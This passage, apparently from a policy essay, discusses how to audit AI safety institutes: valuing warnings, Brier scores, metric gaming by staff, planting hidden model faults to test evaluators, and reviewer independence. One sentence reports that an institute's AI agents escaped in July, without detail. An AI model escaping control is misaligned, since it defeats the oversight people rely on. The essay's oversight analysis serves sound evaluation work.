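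Institute B has better foresight, but whether it is more useful depends on what its warnings cost. Assume that a warning helps only if it comes three months ahead, that each such warning prevents £20 million of harm, and that the government spends *c* million pounds acting on every warning, right or wrong. The value of each institute's warnings, in millions of pounds, is then:

*A: 20 − 5c*

*B: 100 − 30c*

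If acting on a warning costs £1 million, A's warnings are worth £15 million and B's £70 million. If it costs £4 million, A breaks even and B loses £20 million. Their warnings are worth the same when acting on one costs £3.2 million. B is clearly better if ministers respond to a warning with a few extra tests, and may be worse if they respond by delaying a model's release.

Luck could also explain some of the difference. If the two institutes were equally good and nine successes fell at random among their 20 chances, B would lead by three or more about 18% of the time. A reviewer shouldn't reorganise an institute based on ten incidents.

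### Gaming the tests

The easiest way to raise the share of incidents foreseen is to warn about everything. An institute that issued 500 warnings might catch all ten incidents in time, but at £1 million a warning it would do £300 million more harm than good. An institute could also raise the share at lower cost by issuing vague warnings, since "AI agents may behave unexpectedly" fits almost any accident.

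Asking staff to attach a probability to each warning makes this harder. Weather forecasters have long used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If five of 100 possible dangers occur, staff who gave every danger a 90% chance would score 0.77, while staff who gave each one 5% would score 0.0475.

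But staff who dismissed all 100 dangers as impossible would score 0.05, which is almost as good. The Brier score penalizes alarmism heavily but complacency about rare events very little, so reviewers would also need to measure the share of incidents that staff foresaw.

The other measures also have weaknesses. Managers can rename old projects to raise the reported share of time spent on new dangers, or chase fashionable topics. They can also choose evaluations that are easy to repeat, which would improve the re-test results without making the evaluations more relevant. To limit this, the institute could send its warnings to an outside auditor on the day it makes them, and the auditor could read a random sample of project files. Neither step would help much if staff had stopped thinking about unfamiliar dangers.

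Reviewers could check that more directly by planting a danger. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general carried mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints, and screeners reportedly missed them in 67 of 70 attempts. An AI reviewer could give an institute a model with a hidden fault that its usual tests don't cover. This would provide evidence without waiting for a disaster. But somebody has to think of the fault first, so the test can't fully imitate a danger nobody has imagined.

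### When review makes people defensive

If an institute publishes a list of incidents it missed, critics can use the list to find people to blame. Staff might respond by warning about everything, or by discussing their doubts only in conversation so that reviewers can't find them later. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's paperwork because its real work is too hard to judge. The organisation then improves its paperwork, and an institute could do the same by carefully maintaining a register of risks that nobody uses.

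The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board offers a partial remedy. It investigates accidents to find their causes instead of assigning legal liability, and people suing for damages can't use its reports as evidence. An AI reviewer could similarly judge staff by what they knew at the time, publish good decisions along with bad ones, and report totals over several years instead of naming individuals. This protection should cover honest mistakes but not hiding or altering records. Even then, journalists and opposition politicians would look for someone to blame after a serious incident, and some poor managers would escape blame they deserved.

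Dividing the work between reviewers would also help. The National Audit Office and the GAO are best placed to score foresight every two years, since ministers and presidents can't easily stop them. Secrecy needn't prevent this, because the National Audit Office already audits the accounts of Britain's intelligence agencies. Testers from other countries' institutes could repeat the evaluations. A separate investigator should examine serious incidents, including those an institute causes itself. After its agents escaped in July, the British institute investigated its own conduct and chose METR as the outside reviewer. METR is capable, but institutes shouldn't choose their own reviewers.

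Few auditors can judge an evaluation of a frontier AI model without technical help. Most of the people who could provide it work for AI companies, for the institutes or for a handful of evaluators that also depend on the companies for access to models. Reviewers would have to rely on some of these experts, so they should publish each expert's financial interests and bar experts from reviewing tests of a recent employer's models.
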